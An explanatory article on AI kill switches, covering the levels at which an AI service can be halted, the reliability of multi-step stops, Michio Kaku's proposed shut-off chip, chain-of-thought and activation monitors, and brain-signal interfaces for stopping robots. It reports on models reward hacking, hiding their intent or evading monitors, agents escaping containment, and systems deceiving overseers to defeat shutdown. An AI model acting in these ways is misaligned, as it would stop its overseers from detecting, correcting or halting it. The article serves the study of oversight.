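# Kill switches and brain implants for stopping AI systems, and why they are hard to make reliable

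## What a kill switch is and what it has to stop

A kill switch for artificial intelligence is any means of halting an AI system quickly in an emergency. It can be a hardware device, a software command or a legal order that obliges a company to act. The name comes from machinery. In 2026, after a string of hacking incidents involving AI systems, California's governor asked a panel of experts to study emergency shut-offs, and members of Congress had already proposed a law requiring them (The Indian Express, 2026). Human override is a broader term that covers a person's power not only to halt an automated system but also to correct it or take over from it while it runs.

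### The button on the machine

A power saw in a workshop stands in one place, anyone nearby can see the danger, and a stop button is within reach. A European Commission document on emergency stop devices describes a red button on a yellow background that halts the hazardous movement as quickly as possible without creating any further risk. An emergency stop halts the machine at once, even if that wrecks something, whereas an ordinary shutdown follows an orderly sequence that spares the equipment. Designers also plan for a panicked operator or a bystander who has never seen the machine before. *Explosion-proof emergency stop device* (2025), a product notice in the trade publication Controls, Drives & Automation, describes the requirement as a single action by one person, who should not have to think about the consequences.

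Even on a saw, the emergency stop button is a backup to guards and interlocks, which prevent injuries without anyone having to act. Safety standards class the button as a complement to these protections because someone has to recognise the hazard and press it. European machinery law does not require an emergency stop on machines where it would not lessen the risk.

Engineers call a control fail-safe if a fault in the control leaves the machine stopped. In the usual emergency button, current flows through closed contacts while the machine runs. Pressing the button opens the circuit and stops the machine. A broken wire also opens the circuit, so it stops the machine instead of disabling the button. The drawback is that the machine occasionally stops when nothing dangerous is happening.

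A button doesn't work if nobody is left to press it, so a dead man's switch stops the machine when the operator lets go. Every walk-behind mower sold in the United States since 1982 has one, and the blades must stop within three seconds of the user releasing the handle. The switch fails if something other than an attentive operator holds it down. In 2003 a train driver south of Sydney died of a heart attack at the controls, and his slumped body held the pedal down. Many railways now add a vigilance check, in which the driver must release the pedal and press it again whenever a signal sounds.

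The same principle works for a machine that nobody is operating by hand. A keep-alive signal is a message that a system must keep receiving to stay running, so the system stops if the messages stop. In *What even is an AI kill switch?* (September 2026), Mark Nitzberg, who directs the Center for Human-Compatible AI at the University of California, Berkeley, suggested to Hall that data-centre chips could stop working unless they receive a message every minute. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) sets out a chip design based on this principle, on the grounds that nobody can reliably send an "off" command to a shielded, disconnected chip in an unknown place.

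### What there is to switch off

An AI service is spread across several programs and many machines, so there is no single place to put an off switch. When a customer sends a request, an access system checks the account. The request then goes to a harness, an ordinary program that calls the model and gives it memory and tools. The model is a file of numbers, called weights, that were learned in training, and anyone who has the file can copy it. Running the trained model to produce output is called inference, and for a powerful model this takes many chips in many machines. The output returns to the harness, which may carry out a step, such as a search or a payment, and then call the model again. A model connected to tools and run in this loop is called an agent. Network links connect all these parts, and each part needs electricity.

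*AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026), an explainer from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), sorts possible stops by the level at which they act, from physical infrastructure up to software and communications. Each level has at least one "intervention owner", the party with the technical control to carry out a shutdown, which may be neither the developer nor the owner of the technology. Stops at each level can be narrow or broad. For example, a network operator can block one address or cut the links between many, and a data centre operator can disconnect one chip or all of them.

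Applied to the parts of an AI service, the scheme gives very different results from one level to the next:

| Where the stop acts | Who can do it | What halts | What can go on running |
|---|---|---|---|
| User access | The company selling the service | One customer's requests | Every other account |
| Harness | Whoever runs that program | The agent's loop, with its memory and tools | The model, and any other copy of the harness |
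| Inference | The developer or cloud company serving the model | Every user and agent that depends on those servers | Copies of the model on other people's machines |
| Weights | Whoever holds the file | Any later start from that copy | Other copies, and servers that have already loaded the file |
| Network | Data-centre and internet operators | The system's contact with the outside | Computation inside the building, now out of reach of remote commands |
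| Power | The data-centre operator, or the utility outside | Every program that loses its supply | Anything on backup power, and every other site |

Companies already sell kill switches with a narrow scope. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) describes Agent Kill Switch, a product from Salesforce's MuleSoft. An operator can use it to halt a single request, a session, an agent or a whole company account, and it then blocks the credentials that the agent needs. MuleSoft claims that the halt order holds even if the agent tries to evade it, but Axios reports no independent test of that claim.

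The right way to stop an AI system depends on the incident. For a malicious customer of a commercial model, Feldgoise and colleagues suggest blocking an address, restricting access or disconnecting chips. Stopping an agent that has left its contained environment without its operator's knowledge may require several broader measures at once, and the different parties that control them would have to coordinate. Anyone can download and run an open-weight model, so its original developer may control none of the relevant switches. NDTV Profit's *AI 'Kill Switch'*, which relays a Bloomberg report, names such models among the main technical obstacles.

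Thinh Nguyen, a law professor at the University of Florida, argues in USA Today's *AI 'kill switch' could shut internet* that the harness, the code that calls the model, matters more to stopping an AI system than the model does. A harness may be only 20 or 30 lines of code, and if it loses its connection to one company's model, it can call another's. Nguyen concludes that only shutting down the whole internet would guarantee a stop. That is true at most when nobody can find the harness. If the operator knows which server it runs on, they can stop it by ending one program. Nguyen also says that a model without a harness cannot be rogue, but this seems to understate the model's role. A replacement model may be weaker or may refuse the task, and any tendencies that training put into the first model's weights will still be there when someone connects it to a new harness.

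Cutting a data centre's power from inside the building is almost certain to shut it down, but disconnecting it from the grid may not. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, a Brown University white paper (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026), describes six escalating responses to an AI system out of control, from monitoring to disconnection from the grid. Disconnection comes last because it is the least precise and most costly. The paper cites two recent events in which on-site backup power kept data centres running after they lost their grid connection. The US Energy Department relied on the same kind of equipment in July 2026, when it told data centres on the East Coast to run on their own generators and leave grid power for residents' air conditioning, according to Hale's *US Energy Dept tells data centers to use backup generators during heatwave* (2026). Axios' *Cracks appear in the vision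 of off-grid AI data centers* (2026) cites a count of 12 planned projects, with about 10.6 gigawatts of announced capacity, that will hardly depend on the grid because they will draw mainly on power generated on site.

### The five steps of a stop

At any level, a stop works only if five things happen in sequence: someone notices the problem, someone decides to halt the system, the command reaches it, the system halts, and it stays halted. At the saw, one person completes the first three steps in about a second, and the wiring then cuts the power and keeps it off. With an AI service, different people in different organisations may be responsible for each step.

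Noticing that an AI system is misbehaving is already hard. In a risk report on its model Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic described testing automated monitoring on 40 simulated attacks in ten trials. Axios reported that the monitoring missed half of them in every trial and caught only eight every time, so it caught between 23% and 47% of the attacks in an average trial. Anthropic built these attacks to test the monitoring, so the range doesn't show how often it would catch an ordinary fault.

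Deciding to shut down an AI system is harder than deciding to stop a saw because the person has to think about the consequences and, as Nitzberg told Hall, may have to do so before all the information is in. Then the order has to reach someone who can carry it out. ControlAI, which campaigns for mandatory kill switches, warns in *An AI 'Kill Switch'* that a developer who spots a serious problem in another company's system could need hours or days to find the right people and persuade them. The group has an interest in an alarming estimate, but there is some legal support for it. Colgan and colleagues conclude that if private firms will not act voluntarily, the realistic route to a shutdown in the United States is through the courts.

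The last two steps are easy to confuse. A server can halt within seconds while the agent keeps running from a copy elsewhere, or starts again when someone restores the service. Feldgoise and colleagues therefore want anyone issuing a shutdown order to know beforehand how they will verify that it worked. They also want that person to know where the incident originates, which stop would end it with the least disruption, and who owns that stop.

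Suppose that each step succeeds 95% of the time, and that failures are independent, meaning that a failure at one step makes a failure at another neither more nor less likely. The chance that all five succeed is then

0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.95⁵ ≈ 0.77.

A stop built from five rather reliable steps fails in more than one emergency out of five. To bring the whole up to 95%, each step would have to succeed about 99% of the time. (The 95% is an illustration; no measurement stands behind it.)

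A second switch at another level helps less when it depends on the same people to notice a problem and decide to act, as switches in the same company usually do. If only the last three steps are duplicated, the chance of success rises from 77% to 88%. Adding more switches cannot raise it above 90%, the chance that someone both notices and decides (0.95²). By comparison, two completely separate stops, each working 77% of the time, would both fail in only about 5% of emergencies.

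The assumption that these failures are independent is doubtful. A single network outage can disable the monitoring and also block the shutdown order. The problem is worse if the AI system is working against shutdown. Colgan and colleagues point out that a capable system could cause several failures at once, by deceiving the people who would otherwise order a shutdown or by corrupting the information they rely on.

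Suppose nine in ten emergencies are ordinary faults, in which each step of the stop succeeds 99% of the time. In the tenth, a system works against the stop, which cuts each step's success rate to 59%. Across all emergencies, each step succeeds 95% of the time and the whole stop works 86% of the time, which is better than the 77% expected if the steps failed independently. In the adversarial cases, however, the stop works only about 7% of the time. A company that rehearsed only ordinary faults would measure a 95% success rate and would not discover how often the stop fails against an adversarial system.

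### Whether "switch" is the right word

Specialists disagree about whether the term is useful. Michael Vermeer, a senior physical scientist at the research organisation RAND, told Hall that a local cutoff is probably "technically trivial", since someone can unplug a cable. Dylan Baker, a research engineer at the Distributed AI Research Institute, objects to the metaphor, calling the idea of a single kill switch "reductive" because so many interconnected technologies are involved. Eran Kahana of Stanford Law School would keep the term but use it for a collection of actions that stop an AI system, isolate it or safely degrade it.

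Vermeer and Baker disagree less about the engineering than they appear to. Vermeer's remark is about a known building with a willing operator, and he calls the same job almost impossible on a global scale. He also thinks local measures could have been enough for the incidents seen so far. The Indian Express writes that a majority of experts consider AI kill switches impractical, but it cites no survey. Its first reason, that the infrastructure is scattered across many data centres, applies almost entirely to global shutdowns. Its security warning applies to local shutdowns too, because an attacker who gains control of a software kill switch can shut the system down at will.

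Baker has the stronger argument on policy. Drafters can avoid the trap, as the House bill does. DW explains that the bill would have a company disable or throttle a number of technical processes, with no physical switch. But someone who pictures a red button will tend to ask who gets to press it, and pressing it is only the middle of the five steps. A button doesn't ensure that anyone is watching or that the system stays off. Nor does it meet Kahana's condition that companies settle in advance how they will respond when something goes wrong. He told Hall that those without the right policies "have no prayer".

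## Michio Kaku's chip in the robot's brain

Michio Kaku, a theoretical physicist in New York who writes popular books about the future, has proposed an automatic kill switch, a chip in a robot's brain that would shut the robot off if it started to have murderous thoughts. The chip would not be implanted in people or take signals from a human brain. Retellings can make this unclear, partly because "chipping" usually refers to implants in pets or people, and partly because Kaku often immediately goes on to say that humans should one day merge with robots.

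### What Kaku said, and when

Kaku described one version of the idea in an interview recorded on 29 September 2010 by Big Think, a website that publishes interviews with experts. Asked about the singularity, the supposed moment when machines overtake human intelligence, he said he didn't know whether to expect it. Forecasts of the singularity assume that computer power will keep doubling every 18 months, and he thought silicon would reach its physical limits first. He said machines were then as smart as insects and would become as smart as mice, then dogs and cats, and probably monkeys by the end of the century. Monkeys make their own plans and don't have to listen to anyone, so he thought machines could be dangerous at that stage and would put in the chip then.

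Kaku gave nearly the same answer in a Reddit question session in 2018. Rivers (2018) reported it on 22 February in *Robots will need 'chipping' to stop murderous thoughts*, for the British tabloid the Daily Star. This time Kaku's ladder of animals started with a bug and had a rat between the mouse and the cat. He said that robots might become dangerous near the end of the century and even replace humans.

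Kaku places the danger at a different point in his book *The Future of Humanity*, which came out at about the same time. In *Today robots possess the intelligence of a beetle*, an excerpt from the book, the danger begins when robots become self-aware, because they could then set their own goals, which might conflict with ours. He defines self-awareness as the ability to place oneself in a model of the future that serves one's goal. He thinks only humans can do this, because other animals live in the present and act largely on instinct.

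The book and the ladder are hard to reconcile. If animals can't plan ahead, a robot with a monkey's mind would not be self-aware in the book's sense, yet Kaku told Big Think that monkeys are dangerous because they plan. In *Michio Kaku on Interstellar Travel, Artificial Intelligence, and Immortality*, a Curiosity Daily podcast episode about the book, he said that monkeys are self-aware because they know they are not human. An engineer deciding when to install the chip can't test whether robots are "as smart as monkeys", and Kaku's two accounts would give different dates for installing it.

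Kaku has compared the chip to Isaac Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics, from a 1942 short story. He told Big Think that Asimov had advocated "something like that". Under the First Law, a robot may not injure a human or, through inaction, allow one to come to harm. The Second Law requires it to obey human orders unless they conflict with the First, and the Third requires it to protect itself unless that conflicts with either of the others. The robot itself applies these laws when it decides what to do, whereas the chip is a separate device that watches the robot and cuts its power, so it could still work in a robot that ignored its rules. The chip also covers less than the First Law, since a robot that stands by while a child drowns breaks that law without having the murderous thought that would trigger the chip. A robot that the chip has switched off can't rescue anyone either.

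Hiraga, interviewing Kaku for the newspaper Pacific Citizen, asked whether Asimov's laws were sufficient. Kaku didn't assess them and proposed the chip instead. On the podcast, the host asked about people who want robots to kill. Kaku replied that if a robot's master were a serial killer, its laws would contradict each other and it would shut down. As Asimov wrote them, the laws don't contradict each other in this case, because the First Law overrides the order. The robot should refuse the order and can go on working.

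Kaku expects robots to defeat the chip eventually. On Reddit he expected that "centuries from now" robots would evade even the most sophisticated fail-safe, and on the podcast he expected robots of the 22nd century to be able to remove the chip. Both times he said humans should then merge with the robots. He therefore treats the chip as a temporary measure. If robots reach monkey intelligence around 2100 and can remove the chip in the 22nd century, it would protect people for a hundred years at most, and possibly for much less.

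There is no sign that he has withdrawn or revised the idea since 2023, though he has talked more about other risks. Fortune (2023) reported that in August of that year he called chatbots "glorified tape recorders" that splice together human writing from the web, and complained that they can't tell truth from falsehood. In InformationWeek's *Michio Kaku* he suggested that chatbots need a fact checker, and that hardware could help to supervise them. This is the closest he has come to updating the chip. Such a device would be easier to build than the original chip, because it would check what a machine has written and would not have to detect its intentions. He also said he wanted the industry to police itself, without government regulation of chatbots.

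In May 2026, Kaku was still comparing robots' intelligence with that of animals. According to *World-Renowned Physicist*, an automated summary of his interview on the podcast The Diary of a CEO, he said that robots still have the intelligence of insects and that danger begins at the monkey level. The summary doesn't mention a shut-off chip. The *Artificial Intelligence* page of Kaku's official website lists this interview among his appearances, and none of the entries describes a change of mind about the chip.

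### The chip as an engineering specification

Kaku has never published a design. Taken literally, his sentence describes a device that reads the machine's internal states, recognises a murderous thought among them, cuts the power, and stays out of the machine's reach. It combines two of the five steps of a stop, noticing and deciding, in one automatic component. That removes the delay of finding someone with the authority to act, but nobody checks the decision.

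Cutting the power is the easiest part. If the computer that controls the robot is inside its body, a relay on the power line will stop it. If the model runs in a data centre and sends commands over a network, the chip can disable only that one body, while the model keeps running and may be controlling others. Stopping can also cause harm, since a robot that loses power while lifting a patient may drop the patient. The designer therefore needs to make the robot stop safely as well as quickly.

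The chip Kaku describes would not be fail-safe in the engineer's sense, although he calls it that. It acts only when it detects something, so if it broke, the robot would keep running with no protection. A fail-safe chip would instead send a keep-alive signal for as long as it found nothing wrong, and the motors would run only while they received it. Breaking or removing the chip would then stop the robot, which partly addresses Kaku's worry about removal. But the robot must not be able to produce the signal itself, and that is harder to guarantee if the robot is cleverer than the chip's designers.

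Developers, at least, can already read a model's internal states. A neural network passes long lists of numbers through many layers, and researchers call these intermediate numbers activations. A large model computes millions of them for each word it writes. Whoever runs the model can record them all, but they aren't labeled with what they mean.

One way to find out is to train a probe, a small program that sorts activations into categories. Researchers give the model many examples that people have marked as harmful or harmless, record the activations, and adjust the probe until it can distinguish the two groups. The probe then scores activations from new tasks by how closely they resemble those of the harmful group, and a score above a threshold sets off an alarm.

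The probe can only learn a distinction that the people who labelled the examples were able to draw, and they have no agreed definition of harmful intent. A surgical robot plans to cut open a human chest. A model helping a novelist may work out how a character would poison her husband and hide the evidence. Both tasks involve reasoning about injuring or killing someone, but neither is meant to cause harm. If the harmful examples involve knives and poison and the harmless ones are about cooking and tax returns, the probe may learn to detect the subject of killing instead of the intention to harm. Adding surgery and fiction to the harmless examples would help, but only with the kinds of cases that somebody thought to include.

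Intent also depends on facts outside the network. The same plan to mix two chemicals can be part of a chemistry lesson or a murder, depending on who asked for it and how they will use it. If the model has no information that the user is planning a murder, it has no murderous thought for the chip to detect.

Machines can also kill without intending to, as an example from Kaku himself shows. Creighton, in *Powerful predictions for the future from a leading physicist*, reports him saying that a robot takeover is a hundred years away and that the only immediate danger is "automatic killing machines". He imagines a drone with permission to kill any human form it recognises. After "a mistake, a short circuit", it keeps shooting regardless of instructions. His chip would be little use against this drone, because the short circuit isn't a thought, and before the fault the drone's owner wanted it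 to recognise people and fire. A chip that stopped the drone from killing would make the weapon useless, so no army would install it. Limiting where and for how long the drone can fire would do more good, and it wouldn't require knowing what goes on inside the machine.

### Monitors that read a model's reasoning

The closest thing to Kaku's detector in use today is a second model that reads the text a model writes before it gives an answer. Many recent models write out intermediate steps this way, called the chain of thought, and the second model can raise an alarm if it finds signs of misbehaviour in them.

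OpenAI researchers tested this in *CoT Monitoring* (2025) by looking for reward hacking, in which a model exploits a flaw in how its work is scored instead of doing the task. A monitor that read the model's chain of thought could be far more effective than one that saw only its actions and outputs. GPT-4o also successfully monitored o3-mini, a more capable reasoning model. This is encouraging for Kaku's scheme, since his chip might have to monitor a robot cleverer than itself.

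The researchers also tried using the monitor in training, so that the model lost reward when its written reasoning looked bad. A little of this pressure produced more capable and better-behaved agents. But in its account of the work, OpenAI warns that under strong pressure a model can learn to hide its intent and go on misbehaving. It calls the readability of the reasoning "very fragile". A company that finds bad reasoning can therefore train the model to stop writing it, and risk the monitor no longer detecting misbehavior, or leave the text alone and accept that the model will sometimes write things the company doesn't like.

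Developers have since become more cautious about trusting this text. When OpenAI began rolling out GPT-6 Astra to selected customers in September 2026, it reported in the model card a "substantial decrease" in how well monitors can follow the chain of thought. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* adds that Astra did significantly worse on this measure than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol at most output lengths. OpenAI concluded in its safety overview that models of Astra's class could evade its monitors under adversarial conditions.

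That conclusion rests largely on tests in which OpenAI instructed the model to evade monitoring, so it provides little evidence of how often Astra would do so unprompted. OpenAI found no evidence that the model conceals reasoning inside ordinary-looking text, and suggested that evasion may be largely confined to tasks that need little reasoning. It also found Astra less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to break security and safety restrictions overall. But a safety device has to work in the worst case, and an off switch that depends on a legible chain of thought is now less reliable than it was with the previous model. Gizmodo notes that OpenAI had promised to deploy Astra with additional chain-of-thought monitoring. This may help, but it can't recover information that the text no longer contains.

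Future models could write out less of their reasoning. Astra uses looped Transformers, in which the network passes its activations, the numbers it computes internally, through the same layers repeatedly before it produces a word. More of the reasoning can then happen in the activations and less in text. The experts who spoke to Fortune (2026) worried less about Astra itself than that it would lead other companies to take the technique further, until nobody could read a model's reasoning at all. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who runs the forecasting group AI Futures Project, urged OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, to lead work on an industry-wide standard for keeping reasoning open to monitoring.

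If the text does disappear, developers will have to rely more on probes that read activations, which is closer to what Kaku had in mind. They would again have to define a harmful thought in terms of many unlabelled numbers.

OpenAI has also published results from using GPT-5.4 to monitor its internal coding agents. Over five months, the system reviewed tens of millions of records of the agents' work, according to IT Brief UK. About 1,000 conversations triggered moderate-severity alerts, many because staff were deliberately testing the system. None of the real conversations reached the highest severity level, which OpenAI reserves for dangers such as coherent scheming.

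These figures put a rough upper limit on the rate of false alarms. If "tens of millions" means at least 20 million, the monitor raised a moderate alert on at most about one record in 20,000, or 0.005%, and some of those alerts were correct. The number of problems it missed is much harder to estimate. OpenAI reports that the monitor flagged every interaction that employees had separately reported, as well as others, but that comparison can't reveal problems that both the employees and the monitor missed. Anthropic's test with simulated attacks shows that the number of misses can be large.

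### A thousand false alarms a day

Even a very good detector has trouble with rare events. Suppose that a company's AI systems carry out a million tasks a day and that 10 of them are dangerous. The detector catches 99% of the dangerous tasks and wrongly flags only 0.1% of the others. (These are made-up figures, and the detection rate is far better than the one in Anthropic's test.) On an average day it raises

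10 × 0.99 = 9.9 correct alarms, and

999,990 × 0.001 ≈ 1,000 false ones.

That makes about 1,010 alarms, and the share that are real is

9.9 ÷ 1,010 ≈ 0.0098, or about 1%.

The detector wrongly flags only one harmless task in a thousand, but harmless tasks outnumber dangerous ones by about 100,000 to one. If the chip cut the power at every alarm, as Kaku proposes, it would stop about a hundred harmless tasks for each dangerous one. Statisticians call this the base-rate problem. The chip would also miss a dangerous task about once every ten days.

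Catching more of the dangerous tasks hardly changes this. A detector that caught all 10 would still raise 1,000 false alarms, and only about 1% of its alarms would be real. The false-alarm rate matters far more. For half the alarms to be real, the detector could wrongly flag only about one harmless task in 100,000, a hundredth of the rate in the example. An operator can reduce false alarms by raising the threshold, but the detector will then miss more of the dangerous tasks.

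At the rate of OpenAI's moderate alerts, a million tasks a day would produce no more than about 50 alarms, far fewer than 1,010. But nobody knows how many of the 10 dangerous tasks those alarms would catch. If the detector caught 47%, the top of the range in Anthropic's test, it would miss about five of the 10.

False alarms would also be more common in some jobs than others. Most office robots would never trigger one, while a robot in an operating theatre might trigger one every day. The hospital would soon want to remove the chip or raise its threshold, so people would disable the safeguard even if the robot never tampered with it.

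An alarm can send the task to a person for review instead of stopping it straight away. OpenAI's moderate alerts went to human reviewers, and 1,000 alerts in five months is six or seven a day, few enough for people to check. But at 1,010 alarms a day and ten minutes each, review would take about 168 hours a day, or 21 people working eight-hour shifts. Each reviewer would see about one real case every two days. Staying alert would be hard, and a tired reviewer might dismiss a real alarm.

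A second automatic monitor can reduce the reviewers' workload. Suppose it checks the 1,010 flagged tasks, confirming 99% of the dangerous ones and only 1% of the harmless ones. About 20 alarms would then reach a person each day, and half of them would be real. This works only if the two monitors make different mistakes. If both mistake surgery for assault, the second will confirm the first one's false alarms, and the reviewers will gain very little.

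Review also takes time, so the company has to decide whether tasks continue or pause in the meantime. If they continue, a dangerous one has ten more minutes to do damage. If they pause, about 1,000 harmless tasks a day are each delayed by ten minutes. The delay hardly matters for a program sorting invoices, but a surgical robot can't simply pause for ten minutes during an operation.

OpenAI's monitor examined actions after its agents had taken them. AINews reports that the company wants to shorten the delay and eventually have the monitor assess each action before the agent carries it out. Every action, even a harmless one, would then have to wait for the monitor. A second's delay before each command is tolerable for a coding agent, but not for a robot catching a falling glass or a self-driving car that has to brake. In machines like these, the chip would have to make the decision alone,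 within a fraction of a second, and people would have to accept the resulting false alarms.

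## Stopping a machine with signals from a human brain

A person watching a machine may register a mistake before they can move a hand. A brain-computer interface, which turns brain activity into commands for a machine, could in principle use that reaction to stop the machine. Some of these interfaces are caps that record from the scalp, and others are implants. Researchers have used them to correct robot arms and computer cursors. The implant research aims to help paralysed people rather than to control AI, and no one appears to be seriously advocating an AI kill switch implanted in a person.

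### The error signal and the 2017 experiment

When people notice a mistake, their own or someone else's, their brains produce an electrical response called an error-related potential. The voltage at the top of the head dips after about a quarter of a second and then rises. Electroencephalography (EEG), which records voltages through electrodes on the scalp, can typically detect this response within half a second. People don't have to learn to produce the signal, whereas many other brain-computer interfaces require practice or constant concentration.

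In 2017, Salazar-Gomez, DelPreto and colleagues at MIT and Boston University used volunteers' brain signals to correct a robot called Baxter (*Correcting Robot Mistakes in Real Time Using EEG Signals*). Each volunteer sat half a metre from the robot, and a light showed them which of two objects was correct. Baxter then picked an object at random, with a 70% chance of being right, and moved its arm sideways towards it. If the computer detected an error signal from the volunteer's brain, Baxter switched to the other object before reaching forward.

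A switch under the arm signalled to the computer exactly when the movement began. The computer then recorded 800 milliseconds of data from 48 electrodes and kept the data from the nine at the centre of the scalp, where the signal is strongest and blinks interfere less. It compared this recording with the volunteer's average recordings from correct and incorrect trials to calculate a score, and counted a score above a threshold as an error. The calculation took 10 to 30 milliseconds, so nearly all of the delay came from collecting the data.

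The threshold involved a trade-off between two rates. Sensitivity is the share of real errors that the detector catches, and specificity is the share of correct movements that it leaves alone. The team chose the threshold that minimised

cost = √(0.7 × (1 − sensitivity)² + 0.3 × (1 − specificity)²).

A detector that catches 80% of errors but interrupts half of the correct movements has a cost of 0.32. One that catches half of the errors and interrupts 20% of the correct movements has a cost of 0.43. The formula therefore penalizes missed errors more than false alarms, which the team justified by arguing that a missed error could injure someone.

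Of the twelve participants, seven only watched the robot and five controlled it. The team excluded one of the five because he had been meditating. When the researchers later analysed the recordings from the other four, the classifier was right 64% of the time, compared with 56% by chance. It did worse live, when it had fewer trials to learn from. *Brain Responses During Robot-Error Observation* (2017) describes the live performance as around chance level. Robohub's *Mind control* (2017), an article about the project, said people could correct the robot "instantly".

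Even 64% is worse than having no supervisor, because Baxter's first choice was right about 70% of the time. This comparison is a little harsh, since the team deliberately accepted extra false alarms to miss fewer errors. But a factory would be unlikely to install a stop that made its robot less accurate.

A second error signal was more promising. When Baxter did the opposite of what the volunteer wanted, the volunteer's brain reacted again, about twice as strongly. When the system had wrongly made Baxter switch from a correct choice, the classifier recognised this second reaction with 87% accuracy, against 58% by chance. The robot could use the signal to undo a false alarm, but only after starting the wrong movement. The team tested this on recordings, not live.

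### Adding the muscles

Several of the same researchers tried again in 2018 with a robot that moved a power drill to one of three targets on a mock aircraft fuselage. *Plug-and-Play Supervisory Control Using Muscle and Brain Signals*, by DelPreto, Salazar-Gomez and colleagues, describes the experiment. An error signal from the supervisor's brain made the robot halt and wait. The supervisor then chose the right target by flexing a wrist left or right, which electrodes on the forearm detected. A gesture could also stop the robot at any time, even if the computer had missed the brain signal.

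Seven untrained people used the system. The robot chose correctly in 69.5% of trials on its own and in 97.3% after their corrections. Muscle signals probably account for much of the improvement, because the brain classifier was less accurate than the gesture classifier and the supervisors could correct its misses with a gesture. No one was tested using gestures alone, so we can't tell how much each signal contributed. The researchers also removed trials in which people reported being distracted, which is reasonable when testing a classifier, but a real supervisor will sometimes be distracted.

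With the robot running, the software also missed about a third of left gestures and 15% of right ones, usually because someone had made several in quick succession. It detected 17 gestures that nobody had made, about one every 18 minutes. A supervisor could repeat a missed gesture, but can't deliberately repeat an involuntary brain signal.

### Newer results, including implants

Physical actions still help in more recent systems that read brain signals from the scalp. In *An Augmented Reality Brain-Robot Interface for Generalist Robot Arm Manipulation* (2026), a computer decoded people's commands to a robot arm with 70% accuracy on recordings and 86% live. The live system combined successive readings and let users cancel a wrong command by looking away.

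*Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Neural Feedback for Human-Aligned Robot Control* (2025) uses error signals to train a robot rather than to stop one. It simulates human feedback while the robot learns a task, using recordings from 12 people who watched a different robot make mistakes. Noisy signals are better suited to training because it can draw on thousands of readings, while an emergency stop may get only one.

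The strongest recent result comes from implants. *Closed-loop error damping in human BCI using pre-error motor cortex activity* (Gontier, Hockeimer and colleagues, 2026) studied four people with spinal cord injuries who had electrodes in the part of the brain that controls movement. The participants moved a cursor using only their brain activity, which a classifier monitored for signs that the cursor was going off course. Their brain activity changed at least 80 milliseconds before the cursor began to move away from its target, perhaps because they anticipated the mistake.

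Three of them then used the detector live. Whenever it found an error, the computer cut the cursor's speed to 30%. One participant improved on every measure and another reached more targets. The third was already succeeding nearly every time, so he had less room to improve. All three found the task easier. The detector was imperfect and needed recalibrating every day, but it still worked in a man whose implant was nearly ten years old.

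But these participants were correcting their own cursor, not supervising a machine that made its own choices. *Accelerated Robot Learning via Human Brain Signals* (2019) cites evidence that when people see a robot make an error, computers decode the brain response less accurately than they do for other kinds of error. An implant might improve that accuracy, but the cursor experiment didn't test this.

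### Compared with a hand on a button

A brain signal can't make up for a supervisor who hasn't noticed the problem. Liu, Iwane and colleagues (2026), in *Brain‐Computer Interface Training Fosters Perceptual Skills to Detect Errors*, had 32 people steer a cursor with a joystick while the computer sometimes deflected it by a few degrees. People in the group that received ordinary training noticed a three-degree deflection only 37% of the time. The later part of the error signal was almost four times as large when they noticed the deflection as when they missed it, so the machine would get the weakest signal when the person needed help.

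Such an interface may be more useful for training supervisors. The other half of the volunteers received feedback on whether the computer had detected an error signal. After five days, they spotted 90% of six-degree deflections, compared with 77% for the group that had ordinary training.

The supervisor must also understand the task well enough to notice a mistake. The light showed Baxter's supervisor which object was right, but someone watching an AI agent make payments has no such cue. A fraudulent payment can look just like a legitimate one, and it won't produce an error signal if the person is fooled. The classifier also needs to be told when to check for a signal. Baxter's arm had a switch for this, but a software agent can take a harmful step with no visible beginning. Supervisors may also be doing other tasks, and Yasuhara and Nambu (2025), in *Error-related potentials during multitasking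 involving sensorimotor control*, note that the effect of multitasking on these signals is poorly understood.

The interface largely skips the second step of a stop, which is deciding whether to stop. An error signal means that the person has seen something wrong, which isn't the same as wanting the machine to halt. A nurse might see a robot lift a patient awkwardly but judge that stopping halfway would be worse. She could choose not to press a stop button, but the interface could halt the robot on her error signal alone.

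Using a brain signal to skip the decision to press a button doesn't save much time either. The robot Baxter received its correction a little over 0.8 seconds after its arm began to move. In simple laboratory tests, people press a button about a quarter of a second after a light comes on. Judging a robot's choice takes longer, but someone with a hand already on the button could well be as fast as the brain-reading cap. An arm moving at one metre per second travels 80 centimetres in 0.8 seconds, and a software agent may finish several commands in that time. An implant could shorten the delay, but software would still often be faster.

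The base-rate problem also applies to brain signals. The experiment was designed so that Baxter was wrong in three trials out of ten, while a useful factory robot might be wrong once in 1,000 movements. Over those 1,000 movements, a detector that caught 70% of errors and wrongly interrupted 30% of correct movements would stop the robot unnecessarily about 300 times and have a 30% chance of missing the one real error.

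Unlike the usual emergency button, Baxter's interface was not fail-safe. It may detect no error signal, and let the robot carry on, whether the supervisor approves of the movement, is asleep, or has a loose electrode. A designer could add a keep-alive signal that depends on the wearer being awake, like the vigilance check in a train. That would deal with sleep and some equipment faults, but a person who is awake can still miss the danger.

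A brain interface hardly changes the last three steps of a stop, since the order still has to travel through ordinary wires and software. It makes most sense for people who can't use their hands or whose hands are busy. An implant would give them a cleaner and possibly earlier signal, without their having to wear an electrode cap. It wouldn't help them understand the machine, and even operators with a working switch in reach have sometimes been unable to use it well.

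### Keeping pace with AI

Elon Musk argues for brain implants as a way for people to become fast enough to stay involved as machines grow more intelligent, rather than as an off switch. Ma (2024) reports in *Elon Musk says a person with a Neuralink chip could beat a pro gamer* that the long-term goal of Musk's implant company, Neuralink, is to increase the volume of communication between people and AI.

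Musk's reasoning starts from how slowly people communicate. Muskwiki's *Human–AI symbiosis*, a compilation of his statements, quotes his estimate, from a 2024 interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman, that a person averages less than one bit of output per second over a day. He thinks that, to a fast AI, talking to a human would be like talking to a tree, and that a wider channel would keep people in the loop. In Axios' *Elon Musk*, he compares humanity's possible future to that of the apes, which now live in small parts of a world controlled by a more intelligent primate. He hopes that "symbiosis" with AI would spread intelligence widely so that nobody has a monopoly on it. Olson (2026), in *Boosting Your Brain With a Chip Carries a Price*, reports that he still describes Neuralink as a way to keep pace with superintelligent systems that might go awry.

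Kaku also wants humans to merge with machines, but as a last resort, once robots can defeat his chip.

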